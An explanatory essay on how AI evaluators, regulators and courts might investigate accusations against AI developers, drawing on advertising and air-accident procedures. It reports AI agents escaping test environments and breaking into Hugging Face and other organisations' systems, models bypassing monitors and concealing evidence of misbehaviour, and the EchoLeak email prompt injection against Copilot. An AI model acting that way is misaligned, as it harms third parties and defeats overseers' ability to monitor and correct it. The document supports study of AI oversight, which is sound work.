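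OpenAI's conduct in November 2026 gives some support to the argument that a company tends to share more with evaluators it has invited than with an accuser. California had just sued the company, and its complaint said OpenAI had answered the state's subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) takes the quotation from CyberScoop. In the same week, OpenAI offered four evaluators deep access to its internal models and systems. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed the attorney general's office several times. The comparison is imperfect because a company that expects a lawsuit has legal reasons for caution that don't apply to an evaluator it has invited.

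The obvious objection is that an evaluator that refuses to look may help the accused. Suppose an evaluator testing X-4 finds records of a larger model that X should have reported to its regulator. If the evaluator only measures, its report on X-4 will leave out the larger model. Readers may take the report as a good sign about X as a whole, and X can cite it against the rival. Developers do use outside work in their defence. When California sued, OpenAI's spokesman mentioned the independent report on the Hugging Face attack that the company had commissioned and published.

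METR was aware of this danger. In an online exchange after the clarification, it said it had wanted to dispel the idea that it officially oversaw all the big developers and would speak up if anything really worrying happened. An evaluator that states clearly what it did not examine makes its report harder to misuse. This keeps readers from drawing the wrong conclusion, but it does not reveal the larger model.

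A sensible version of this view would therefore let evaluators report evidence of serious lawbreaking to a regulator if they come across it. They would not be investigating, because they would neither look for such evidence nor decide what it meant. Developers would presumably be a little more guarded, but much less so than if any competitor could trigger an examination.

### Scarce expert staff

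Few people can test advanced AI systems well. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues give the example of testing whether a model would help a biology novice engineer a dangerous pathogen. The evaluators may need questions from specialists, classified data on existing engineered pathogens, and people who can bypass the model's safeguards. Much of this expertise is in the private sector. An investigation of company X would require some of the same people, because a lawyer who reads an AI agent's records may not recognise an attempt to escape.

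METR's study of Anthropic, which took six people 11 weeks, gives a rough idea of the effort involved. If each accusation took as much work, ten a year would require 660 person-weeks, or about 14 full-time staff. Ten would be a low number if accusations were easy to file. American companies bring roughly 80 challenges a year against each other's advertising before a single industry body, according to Food Safety Magazine. Many accusations would concern one past event at one company, while the same 14 people could be testing new models before millions of people use them.

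Disputes also bring legal work. In October 2025, two small advocacy groups, Encode and The Midas Project, said that OpenAI had subpoenaed them in connection with its lawsuit against Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor. OpenAI wanted Encode's communications with lawmakers and former OpenAI employees about a California AI law, and all of The Midas Project's communications with journalists, lawmakers, former OpenAI employees and other groups. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that OpenAI was looking for conflicts of interest or ties to competitors and denied trying to intimidate anyone. These groups campaign and do not test models, but an evaluator that had confirmed a rival's charge could expect the same questions about its funders and contacts, and would have to spend researchers' time answering them.

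A shortage of staff is a reason to choose cases carefully, but less clearly a reason to refuse them all. In the exchange about its role, METR said that it could not promise thorough evaluations of all the top developers at short notice. It added that companies' unwillingness to share access and information limited outside evaluation more than its own lack of capacity did. If that was right, turning away accusations would not have produced many more tests. The agreements of 2026 may have changed this, since evaluators now have more access and need people to use it.

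Some investigations also improve later tests. An evaluator that has studied how agents escaped from one test environment will know better what to look for in the next. This benefit is largest for serious incidents and much smaller for a competitor's complaint about exaggerated safety claims.

### Complaints as a weapon

A rival can write a complaint in an afternoon that may take the accused developer months to answer. News of an evaluator's investigation could hurt the developer's sales or its next funding round, even if the evaluator later finds nothing. A rival could time its complaint for the week before the developer releases a model, and might also learn something about the developer's methods from the published findings.

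AI companies and their owners already ask public authorities to act against one another. Musk sued OpenAI over its plan to end its nonprofit board's control of the company and asked California's attorney general to join the suit. The attorney general's office declined in April 2025. It wrote that Musk had not adequately shown how his suit would benefit the public, and that he seemed to want OpenAI's charitable assets for his own purposes, according to TechRider.ro's *Procurorul general din California refuză să se alăture procesului intentat de Musk*, a Romanian version of a Reuters story. Two months earlier, a group led by Musk had offered $97 billion for control of OpenAI.

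Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026) reports that a year later OpenAI similarly urged the attorneys general of those two states to investigate Musk for "improper and anti-competitive behavior". OpenAI sent the letter a few weeks before a trial between the two sides. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, also alleged in an interview with The Sacramento Bee (2026) that Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had colluded against OpenAI.

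An attorney general can turn down such requests because the law makes him responsible for judging the public interest. An evaluator has no such authority. If it refused to examine Musk's charge, he could say it was protecting a company that gave it access. If it agreed, OpenAI could say it was working for a competitor. Either company might then use the episode to cast doubt on the evaluator's next capability test, however well the evaluator had done it.

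But Musk's lawyer replied to the attorney general that philanthropic leaders and former OpenAI employees also wanted to stop the restructuring, and they had no rival company to promote. An evaluator that ignored all competitors' accusations would miss some true ones, because competitors have the technical knowledge and the incentive to notice what others overlook. The risk of abuse is a strong reason to make accusers produce evidence before anyone opens an examination, but a weaker reason to have no procedure.

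### What regulators and courts can do

Evaluators also can't compel a witness to testify or impose a remedy, and most have no procedure for hearing the defence. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, can do all three, sometimes with a court's help.

In November 2023, the FTC voted 3–0 to authorise the use of compulsory demands for ten years in investigations of AI products. These civil investigative demands work much like subpoenas and can require documents, information and testimony. An employee of an AI company can refuse an interview with METR without legal consequences, but if they ignore an FTC demand, the agency can ask a court to enforce it.

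The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy*. It asked for marketing materials, privacy policies, and documents about recent incidents in which the companies' agents had entered other organisations' systems without permission.

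The FTC is looking for unfair or deceptive practices, which can include misleading the public about what a product does, as The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* explains. An accusation that a developer broke a public safety promise could fit that description well. The charge about X's secret model would fit less easily, unless X had told its customers something false about the model.

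California has gone further and sued OpenAI. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and served a subpoena around the end of that month. He filed the suit on 16 November, alleging that OpenAI had misled the public about how safely it tested its models. OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) says that the company reported these cases itself and that nobody has confirmed them as 80 separate cyberattacks.

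The state claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a community or a considerable number of people. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. No court has ruled on either claim.

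Bonta is asking for remedies that no evaluator could impose. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct. He also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently and reach a much larger total, but an order to change OpenAI's practices would probably matter more.

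The suit may also bring out facts through discovery, the stage at which each side must hand relevant evidence to the other. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, that discovery could produce a fuller account of what happened. Private accusers can go to court too. *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* (Atkins, 2026) reports that a public interest law nonprofit sued OpenAI on 29 September over the same attack.

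Critics of this view say authorities are too slow. FTC investigations can take years, as Myrow notes, and California could settle its case before the public learns much. Bonta sued four months after the attack, which is quick by legal standards, but METR and Redwood Research had examined the attack in August, before he opened his formal investigation. If a judge orders better safeguards in 2028, the company may by then train or test its models differently.

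Authorities are also short of expertise. Bonta's figure of 80 incidents came from OpenAI, and his office says it doesn't know the full extent of the problem because OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions. A subpoena can produce a million log entries, but authorities still need people who can interpret them. One way to address this shortage is to appoint independent experts, as the European Commission has the power to do when it evaluates a model.

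Regulators can also have political interests. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also sits on the White House's AI task force. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* describes the task force as aimed more at American industry leadership than at regulation. If Ferguson cleared or condemned a foreign developer, the developer might reasonably wonder whether his role on the task force had influenced him more than his role at the FTC.

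Supporters of measurement alone can accept most of this and still hold their position. They say that if regulators lack experts, the remedy is to lend them some. Thurnherr and colleagues cite a comparison of nine auditing systems in other industries. It found that public bodies, or private auditors they appointed, tended to do more of the auditing where risks were high and information was sensitive. The comparison concerned routine audits, and it also found that too much public involvement can make them less efficient. But it suggests that evaluators could have a role in accusations without investigating on their own initiative.

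### The evaluator as expert witness

The California case raises questions that a judge can't answer from legal training, such as whether OpenAI could have foreseen that its agents would break out and whether the test environment had flaws that a competent engineer would have noticed. American courts get help with such questions from expert witnesses, who may give opinions based on specialised knowledge. Ordinary witnesses mostly have to stick to what they saw or did.

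Each side in a court case can hire its own experts, and California law also allows a judge to appoint one to investigate, write a report and testify. In rough outline, a judge who appointed an evaluator would set the questions and order the company to provide the necessary records. The evaluator would test the models or examine the records and write its report. Lawyers for both sides would then question the evaluator, including about its funding and ties to competitors, and the court would decide whether anyone broke the law.

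This arrangement avoids several of the difficulties with accusations. The evaluator's access comes from a court order, so the accused can't end it by withdrawing consent. The accuser has to persuade a court to take the case seriously before the evaluator spends weeks on it. The evaluator can also report that the timing of an attack was consistent with a known fault in the test environment without judging whether OpenAI was negligent.

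METR would be an awkward choice as a neutral expert on the Hugging Face attack because it has already published its own examination of the attack and now has a continuing agreement with OpenAI. It might still have to give evidence about what it found. In September, Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI, source says* reported, citing a source, that the FTC planned to compel testimony from executives at top AI developers and at METR. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that the commission also intends to send demands to outside organisations.

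Evaluators can therefore be drawn into a dispute without agreeing to it. A developer that knows this may be more careful about what it shows them, so the access argument applies here too. It is weaker, though, because an evaluator that is legally compelled to testify has not chosen a side, and a developer would find that easier to accept than an evaluator volunteering to help its rival.

The role has limits. An expert answers the questions that a judge or a party asks, and may notice something more alarming that nobody asked about. If the parties settle early, the expert may never testify. Most importantly, the role requires a lawsuit, which is an expensive way to settle a dispute about whether a company's safety claims are exaggerated.

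### How advertisers' rivals bring their complaints

The American advertising industry has a cheaper procedure for such quarrels. In 1971 it set up the National Advertising Division (NAD), which now belongs to the nonprofit BBB National Programs. Any company or non-governmental organisation can challenge the truth of a national advertisement before it, as BBB National Programs' *File an Advertising Challenge* explains. The usual procedure has five steps:

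1. The challenger sends a letter that explains why particular claims are misleading and includes supporting evidence.
2. The NAD checks that the complaint is reasonable, made in good faith and about national advertising, and then invites the advertiser to take part.
3. The advertiser submits its evidence for the claims. It can ask the NAD to keep confidential data from the challenger.
4. Both sides file written arguments and meet the NAD, which issues a written decision.
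5. The advertiser states whether it will change the advertisement or appeal to a review board.

The NAD's rules give competitors less to gain from a weak complaint. Neither side may use the decision for publicity, according to Clavio and Carrafiello's *How to stop false advertising without filing a federal lawsuit*. An advertiser has an automatic right of appeal, while a challenger must ask permission. If an advertiser promises to change its claims and doesn't, the challenger can ask the NAD to check.

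Taking part is voluntary, but if an advertiser declines or later ignores the decision, the NAD refers the matter to the FTC for possible enforcement. JD Supra reports that the NAD referred ViiV Healthcare, which makes an HIV drug, to the FTC and the Food and Drug Administration after it chose not to answer a challenge from its competitor Gilead. The NAD also referred The a2 Milk Company, which had declined to defend its claim that its milk was easier to digest.

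Most companies cooperate with the NAD. Corporate Counsel Business Journal's *Gain With Less Pain* reports that the NAD published decisions in 93 cases in 2012, two-thirds of them brought by competitors, and that no more than eight advertisers had refused to take part in any one year. An NAD attorney quoted in Adweek's *When to Choose Between a Lawsuit or Filing a Challenge* warned companies that betting on the FTC to ignore a referral "is unlikely to pay off".

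The National Advertising Division (NAD) already handles claims about AI. It objected when Apple advertised AI features as "available now" although some had not been released. In August 2026 it decided a case about SafelyYou, which had advertised its AI system as "proven" to reduce falls among people in care. The company's own report acknowledged that its studies could not show causation, according to Kilpatrick's *AI Claims Under the Microscope*. Evaluators face the same problem when a developer cites a narrow test to support a broad claim that its model is safe.

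The procedure works largely because the accused has to support its own claim. Suppose company X advertises that outsiders test every model it trains. A rival could challenge this without proving that a secret model exists, and X would have to produce evidence for the claim. The confidentiality rule would let X show a list of its models to the NAD but not to the rival, though the rival would then struggle to dispute the list.

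If X had never advertised anything about its other models, the rival would have nothing to challenge. *Dispute Resolution* notes that the NAD's definition of advertising covers paid commercial messages. A developer's published safety policy or risk report would probably fall outside that definition. The NAD's staff attorneys are used to judging evidence for advertising claims, but they would need technical help to tell whether X had given them a complete list of its training runs.

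The NAD is also hard to reconcile with the view that only public authorities should hear accusations. It is a private body that has heard competitors' complaints for more than 50 years without the power to compel anyone. Defenders of measurement alone would answer that hearing disputes is the NAD's main job. It does not depend on Gilead or Apple for future access to their laboratories, whereas METR depends on OpenAI and Anthropic for such access. These defenders could accept a similar forum for AI companies if it was separate from the evaluators, hired them as experts when needed, and could refer uncooperative companies to an authority with the power to compel them.

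## The case for establishing technical facts without assigning blame

Some people want evaluators to investigate without waiting for a court to appoint them, as long as they only establish facts. On this view, an evaluator could determine whether company X trained the model its rival describes, when, and what the model can do. Regulators, courts and the public would then decide whether anyone at X deserved blame.

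Supporters of this view expect X's engineers to talk more freely to someone who isn't looking for a culprit. Air accident investigators have worked on this principle since the 1950s, and METR has proposed a similar approach to AI incidents.

### METR's proposal of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. A propensity is what a model tends to do, rather than what it can do. METR wants AI companies to systematically record cases where their agents act against human intentions, and to have the most serious ones investigated in depth. Ideally, independent researchers would lead these investigations, or at least review them closely.

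According to The Decoder, investigators would first establish the scope and character of the misbehaviour:

- which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards active
- how the agent's reasoning developed during the incident
- whether the agent took active steps to deceive people
- whether different copies of the model colluded
- whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances

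Investigators would then look for the root cause. Particular runs of reinforcement learning might have rewarded the behaviour, or it might have emerged suddenly. They would also judge whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably address the root cause.

Investigators can answer most of the questions about scope by reading logs, but they can't learn from logs alone what an agent would have done in other circumstances. METR therefore wants them to run all the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They would also need complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and permission to run automated classifiers over the training data, for example to count similar incidents during training. The most thorough investigations would include ablation tests, in which researchers retrain the model without part of its training data to see how that part influenced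 it. Retraining a large model is expensive, so developers would probably agree to this only on a small scale or after a very serious incident.

These questions are mostly about what METR calls the model's "motives", not the motives of the people who trained it. This makes it easier to keep blame out of the investigation. An engineer can explain how a training run rewarded cheating without being asked whether they should have noticed it.

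METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests starting with narrower ones that would give the public basic facts sooner. The proposal also covers how investigators should share their findings. A month later, in its own report on the Hugging Face attack, METR said that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions except where noted (statement reproduced in beSpacific, 2026).

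Anthropic's experience suggests that early reports should describe what happened and offer little explanation of why. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cyber evaluations. It described them as closer to operational failures, because Claude had apparently believed its targets were part of a simulation. Anthropic has since withdrawn that explanation and now thinks Claude's reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real.

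Anthropic tested the original explanation by re-running the models from particular points in the transcripts and changing the evidence they saw. Clearer evidence that it was not in a simulation did not meaningfully change Claude Mythos 5's behaviour. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Readers could not have learned this from the original transcript, because the model repeatedly said there that it was in a simulation.

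OpenAI revised its account too. It says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the attack primarily as a security issue, and later as the result of models using misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Early accounts can also make behaviour seem more worrying than it is. The post *If we had a misalignment warning shot* notes that when researchers have looked closely at alarming behaviour, they have largely found benign explanations. An investigator who reported only an alarming action could therefore mislead readers, even if every fact in the report was correct.

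But outside investigators might not find the cause even with everything on METR's list. Anthropic searched its own training data and could not identify a single root cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning. It found examples of such reasoning in training, but they did not become more common as training went on.

Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate these three incidents and a fourth that Anthropic found later. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. It runs for eight weeks at first, and the two sides can extend it. METR has also raised about $71 million in commitments, partly to investigate incidents, so money is less of an obstacle than it once was.

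### Why manufacturers talk to crash investigators

The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, maintains the international rules for air accident investigation in Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation. According to Annex 13, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents, and it is "not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability". Countries must keep any proceedings about blame separate from the safety investigation. They must also restrict the use of witness statements and cockpit recordings for other purposes, unless an authority decides that the benefit of disclosure outweighs the harm to future investigations.

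These rules make witnesses more willing to admit mistakes. A pilot who misread an instrument can help investigators understand why it was easy to misread, but may claim not to remember if they expect the interview to reach a prosecutor. Similarly, an engineer who left an AI test environment connected to the internet may be candid or evasive depending on who will see the answer.

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aviation accidents. It has too few specialists to know every aircraft in detail, so it invites organisations to take part as "parties". A typical investigation involves them as follows:

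1. The NTSB chooses parties whose employees, activities or products were involved in the accident and who can provide suitable technical staff. These might be the airline, the aircraft and engine manufacturers and the pilots' union. The Federal Aviation Administration takes part by right.
2. The parties' specialists join working groups under NTSB investigators, examine the wreckage and records, and help to establish the facts. The parties may not send lawyers or insurers to represent them.
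3. Each party can submit its own proposed findings.
4. The NTSB does the analysis itself, determines the probable cause and publishes its report.

The manufacturer learns quickly whether other aircraft have the same fault, and it can correct technical errors before the NTSB publishes them. It can also lose these benefits. In 2024 the NTSB stopped giving Boeing information from its investigation of a door plug that blew out of a 737 MAX 9, because Boeing had discussed the investigation with reporters.

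A manufacturer may steer investigators away from its own mistakes. The NTSB's control of the analysis provides some protection, as does the presence of parties with conflicting interests. For example, a pilots' union has good reason to challenge a manufacturer that blames the crew. An evaluator working inside a single AI developer usually has no opposing parties to provide this check. Under a party system, Hugging Face's engineers could have joined the same working groups as OpenAI's.

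US law also forbids the use of any part of an NTSB accident report in a civil suit for damages arising from the accident. Under the NTSB's regulations, this applies to the board's report, which contains its conclusions about the cause, but courts can admit its investigators' factual reports as evidence. Victims' families can therefore use the measurements and records, but have to prove fault with their own experts. Manufacturers can more safely discuss a design weakness with investigators because plaintiffs can't present the board's conclusion to a jury as an official verdict.

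METR can't offer OpenAI or Anthropic this protection. It can promise to leave blame out of its report, but no equivalent law stops a plaintiff from trying to use the report to prove negligence. An exact copy of the aviation rule might not be enough, because California wants remedies from OpenAI, such as civil penalties, that are not ordinary damages. Legislators who wanted developers to speak freely would have to decide whether to protect them from claims like these, and that protection would make it harder for a state to enforce its laws.

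Manufacturers also talk to the NTSB because it can issue subpoenas. The no-blame rules encourage people to say more than a subpoena would force them to, but the subpoena keeps them from refusing to take part. METR's proposal has only the no-blame incentive unless a government adds subpoena power.

A developer would also want to know that investigators could keep its secrets. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. Attackers had stolen a key for accessing publicly available models and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but an organisation that held several developers' transcripts and training data would be a much more attractive target.

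### What investigators need to collect

Aircraft carry recorders that can survive a crash, but the evidence about an AI agent depends largely on what its developer decided to keep. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out what that evidence should be. Its framework borrows from aviation and other dangerous industries, where investigators look for a chain of causes behind an accident.

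They distinguish three kinds of cause. System factors are choices in training and design that make an agent prone to fail. Contextual factors come from the particular situation, such as a web page with malicious instructions. Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent handles a task, for example when it overlooks a warning or misunderstands what a user wants. Investigators need three sorts of information to tell these causes apart:

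| Information | Examples | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Prompts, web pages the agent read, its reasoning, its actions, timestamps | What the agent saw and did, and in what order |
| System documentation and access | Training methods, change logs, exact model version and settings, access to the model | Whether a recent change introduced the fault, and whether the behaviour recurs |
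| Information about tools | Permissions, data the tools returned, errors, the tool's state before and after | What the agent could reach, and whether a tool malfunctioned |

Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data. Public information showed that Copilot's filters had not stopped the instructions, but not whether Copilot had misclassified them as the user's own request or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. These explanations call for different fixes, and investigators would need Copilot's logs and reasoning to tell which is correct. Public databases of AI incidents rarely contain such material because they depend on news reports and voluntary submissions.

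Developers also often delete logs of how their systems are used. When Ezell and colleagues wrote their paper, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a violation of its policies. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for the companies to store nothing. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers store complete logs for an initial period, extend that period if an investigation becomes necessary, and keep logs longer when agents do riskier work, such as managing someone's money.

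Establishing technical facts without assigning blame works better for incidents than for accusations. A developer that knows its agent has broken into another company can preserve the logs that day. If a former employee accuses a developer of something six months after it happened, an ordinary deletion policy may have erased the logs, and an investigator would struggle to tell this from destruction of evidence. Agents may also interfere with the records. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and urged developers to protect their monitoring tools as carefully as critical security systems.

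### Proposals for a federal investigator

In September 2026, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI argued in The Guardian that the United States needs an equivalent of the National Transportation Safety Board for AI. They pointed out that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts of the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's conduct. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined the attack had done so with OpenAI's consent. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes their article.

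The proposed federal body could compel documents and testimony, examine the AI systems involved and bring in outside experts such as METR. The proposal would also limit the body in ways that address several of the worries about complaints from competitors. It would open an investigation only after a clear trigger and would examine only the incident that triggered it. The law would protect certain confidential information, and a single agency would have priority so that developers did not have to answer the same questions from several agencies.

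The limits matter because there are so many potential cases. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) relays an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models had bypassed monitors and guardrails. Most of the results were not public, and there was no known tangible harm. If every bypass triggered a federal investigation, the agency could not keep up. Investigating only incidents that involved, for example, unauthorised access to another organisation's systems would leave far fewer cases, but would exclude a model that repeatedly tried to escape and failed.

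The US government has already tried something similar for cyberattacks. President Biden created the Cyber Safety Review Board by executive order in 2021, partly on the NTSB's model. Its members came from government and private companies, and it had no power to issue subpoenas. The Trump administration cut the board in January 2025, as Mother Jones reports. The NTSB is harder to remove because Congress established it by statute. An AI investigator would need a similar statutory basis to survive a finding that embarrassed the government or a company close to it.

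Congress has shown some interest in the facts. On 30 September 2026, a Senate subcommittee heard from METR's president, Chris Painter. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) said it was critical that policymakers have "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed from AI systems". Evaluators would have a similar role under the no-blame view, providing the facts while elected officials decided what to do about them.

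### An accusation without an incident

When the NTSB investigates a crash, it already knows that the crash happened, but the rival's accusation that company X is secretly training a model to help design pathogens may concern something that never happened. METR's proposal and the one by Arnold and Llerena both start with an incident, so neither clearly covers this accusation.

An evaluator could still take the same approach by turning the charge into questions that don't presuppose guilt. It might ask which training runs above a certain size X carried out between January and June, which computers X used, and what happened to the resulting models. If the evaluator found the model, it could test whether the model helps with pathogens. It could report all this without saying whether X was obliged to tell its regulator or whether the rival acted in good faith.

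But if the evaluator finds nothing, it will be hard to know how much that means. Anthropic had this difficulty even though it controlled all its records and was looking for a fairly specific kind of event. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. The search missed some other transcripts in which Claude could have reached the internet, and Anthropic later found a fourth incident among them. It noticed the gap only while assembling material to share with METR.

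Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The result is reassuring, but it depends on the initial scan flagging the right transcripts and Claude judging them correctly.

In X's case, a careful evaluator would report something like "we found no training run above this size in the records of these three data centres between January and June". X would probably shorten this to "independent investigators found no secret model". The rival would reply that X had used a fourth data centre. Both responses are predictable even if the evaluator states which records it could not check.

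Opening the investigation also implies more about the company than it does after a plane crash. The NTSB investigates accidents whoever may be at fault, so sending a team to an airport implies nothing about the aircraft's manufacturer. An evaluator that announces a search for a secret pathogen model at X casts suspicion on X from the start, though routine visits to X and its competitors would avoid some of that suspicion.

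The rival would also fit awkwardly into a party system. Manufacturers and airlines are included because they contribute knowledge about their own products and operations. X's rival might know a good deal about training such models, but it would see X's methods if it joined the working group. The evaluator would have to take the rival's evidence, question its staff and then keep it out of the rest of the investigation.

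X might still prefer this kind of investigation. If the charge is false, X gets an answer from someone with technical knowledge without waiting years for a court ruling. The evaluator doesn't have to call the rival a liar, so the rival can drop the matter without admitting anything.

### When the finding is that the company knew

Fact and blame are hardest to separate when the fact is what someone knew. The Hugging Face attack is an example. Jackson and Ford (2026) write in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that OpenAI missed several chances to notice what its agents were doing. An internal team had seen an agent using a message board as early as late May, more than a month before the attack.

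The team saw this behaviour, a fact that investigators could confirm from messages or interviews. Calling it a missed chance implies that the team should have recognised what it was seeing and could have acted on it. To justify that claim, an investigator would need to know how unusual the behaviour seemed at the time, whom the team told, and whether those people had the authority to stop the tests. Some of these are also questions of fact, but whether a reasonable company would have stopped the tests is a judgement about OpenAI's conduct.

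Readers tend to judge the developer even if the investigator doesn't. Before OpenAI had published its technical report, Zvi, in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, estimated from public information that the company had taken about a week to realise its model was responsible. He commented that the timeline "remains unclear, but it is damning". He may well have been right. Either way, publishing only a list of dates would not have kept an evaluator out of an argument about OpenAI's competence.

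Evaluators could protect staff by reporting only what the model did and leaving out what people knew, but this could easily hide the most useful finding. Ezell and colleagues describe a classification of aviation accidents that includes poor supervision and organisational influences as well as individual operators' errors. If X's managers ignored three warnings about a model, a report that mentioned only a faulty setting would lead X to correct the setting and carry on ignoring warnings.

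Official investigators do report failures by people and companies. The NTSB attributed the 2013 crash of an Asiana Airlines jet at San Francisco partly to the crew's mismanagement of the descent. In 2024 the Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into government officials' email, and that the company's security culture was inadequate. Most people would call both findings blame. When the NTSB says it doesn't assign blame, it is mainly describing what its reports are for and how courts may use them. An evaluator without those legal protections can't rely on the same distinction, so it has to word its findings more carefully.

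For X, the evaluator could report that the safety team sent its assessment to the chief executive on 3 March, that the chief executive replied the next day, and that training continued until June. It would not add that the chief executive acted recklessly. X could challenge each statement by producing a record that contradicts it, and a regulator could use them all as the starting point for its own case. International inspectors have separated facts from blame in a similar way. Their fact-finding missions in Syria established whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them.

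The harder objection is that a rule against blame suits accidents better than deception. Crash investigators offer protection from blame because most people involved did not want the crash and can help prevent the next one. Someone who hid a pathogen model from a regulator already knows why, and can do little to prevent further concealment beyond not doing it again. An evaluator who promised not to assign blame might get a few engineers to talk, but the people who arranged the concealment would still have good reasons to lie.

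Under American aviation law, the NTSB must give up its priority in an investigation to the FBI if the attorney general, after consulting the NTSB's chair, finds reason to think that someone may have caused the accident by an intentional criminal act. An evaluator investigating company X might similarly begin with an open question about training runs and then discover that someone had falsified the list of runs. The evaluator would then need to refer the case to a body with powers that METR does not have.

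## The case for a power to investigate accusations, including covert programmes

Some people want a body with the power to investigate accusations to exist before anyone needs it. After a credible accusation, it could examine the accused developer's records and computers and interview its staff, with or without the developer's consent. It might be a regulator with its own technical staff, an evaluator appointed under a statute, or an international inspectorate if the accused is a state.

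The main argument for a body with the power to investigate is that developers who choose what evaluators see will not show them a model they are hiding. Although evaluators can learn a good deal from voluntary testing about the models developers are willing to show, they can learn very little about the worst cases.

A developer's refusal to admit inspectors is weak evidence of guilt, because innocent companies also refuse when they have trade secrets to protect or deadlines to meet. A guilty company can give the same excuses. A duty to admit inspectors would prevent companies from using those excuses to refuse. It would also help an innocent developer, which could point to a search it had no power to limit.

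### Auditing the whole company

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes what outside auditors would need to rule out deception by a developer. Its more than 40 authors include staff of METR and Apollo, though most did not necessarily endorse every claim. In an audit, as the paper defines it, outsiders use deep access to non-public information to rigorously verify a developer's safety and security claims and to compare its systems and practices with relevant standards.

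They want auditors to examine the company as a whole because a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. A developer typically has many models, including research versions, customer versions and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor could truthfully report that the flagship model is well controlled while a riskier one runs elsewhere. The developer might also relax a filter after the test, or combine components that are safe separately into a system that isn't. It might protect its public product well but leave its stored models poorly secured, so that a thief could take one and use it without the safeguards.

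Auditors would look at the company's models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance. The hardware matters most for a covert programme because training a large model takes a great deal of computing power. If the company can't explain what some of its computers did in a given month, it may have poor records or it may be hiding a training run. Examining governance would help auditors decide how far to trust the records. For example, they could find out who wrote a safety report and what that person stood to gain.

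Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how confident an auditor can be:

| Level | Duration | Main access | What auditors could find | What they could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off; some internal documents; key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Undisclosed systems; any intentional concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
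| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some access to model internals; samples of training logs; computing records; staff from several departments | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; practice that departs from policy | Undisclosed training runs; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Internals of all models; training data; detailed computing accounts; internal messages about safety; all relevant staff | Most concealment; large undisclosed runs, if the computing accounts are adequate | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
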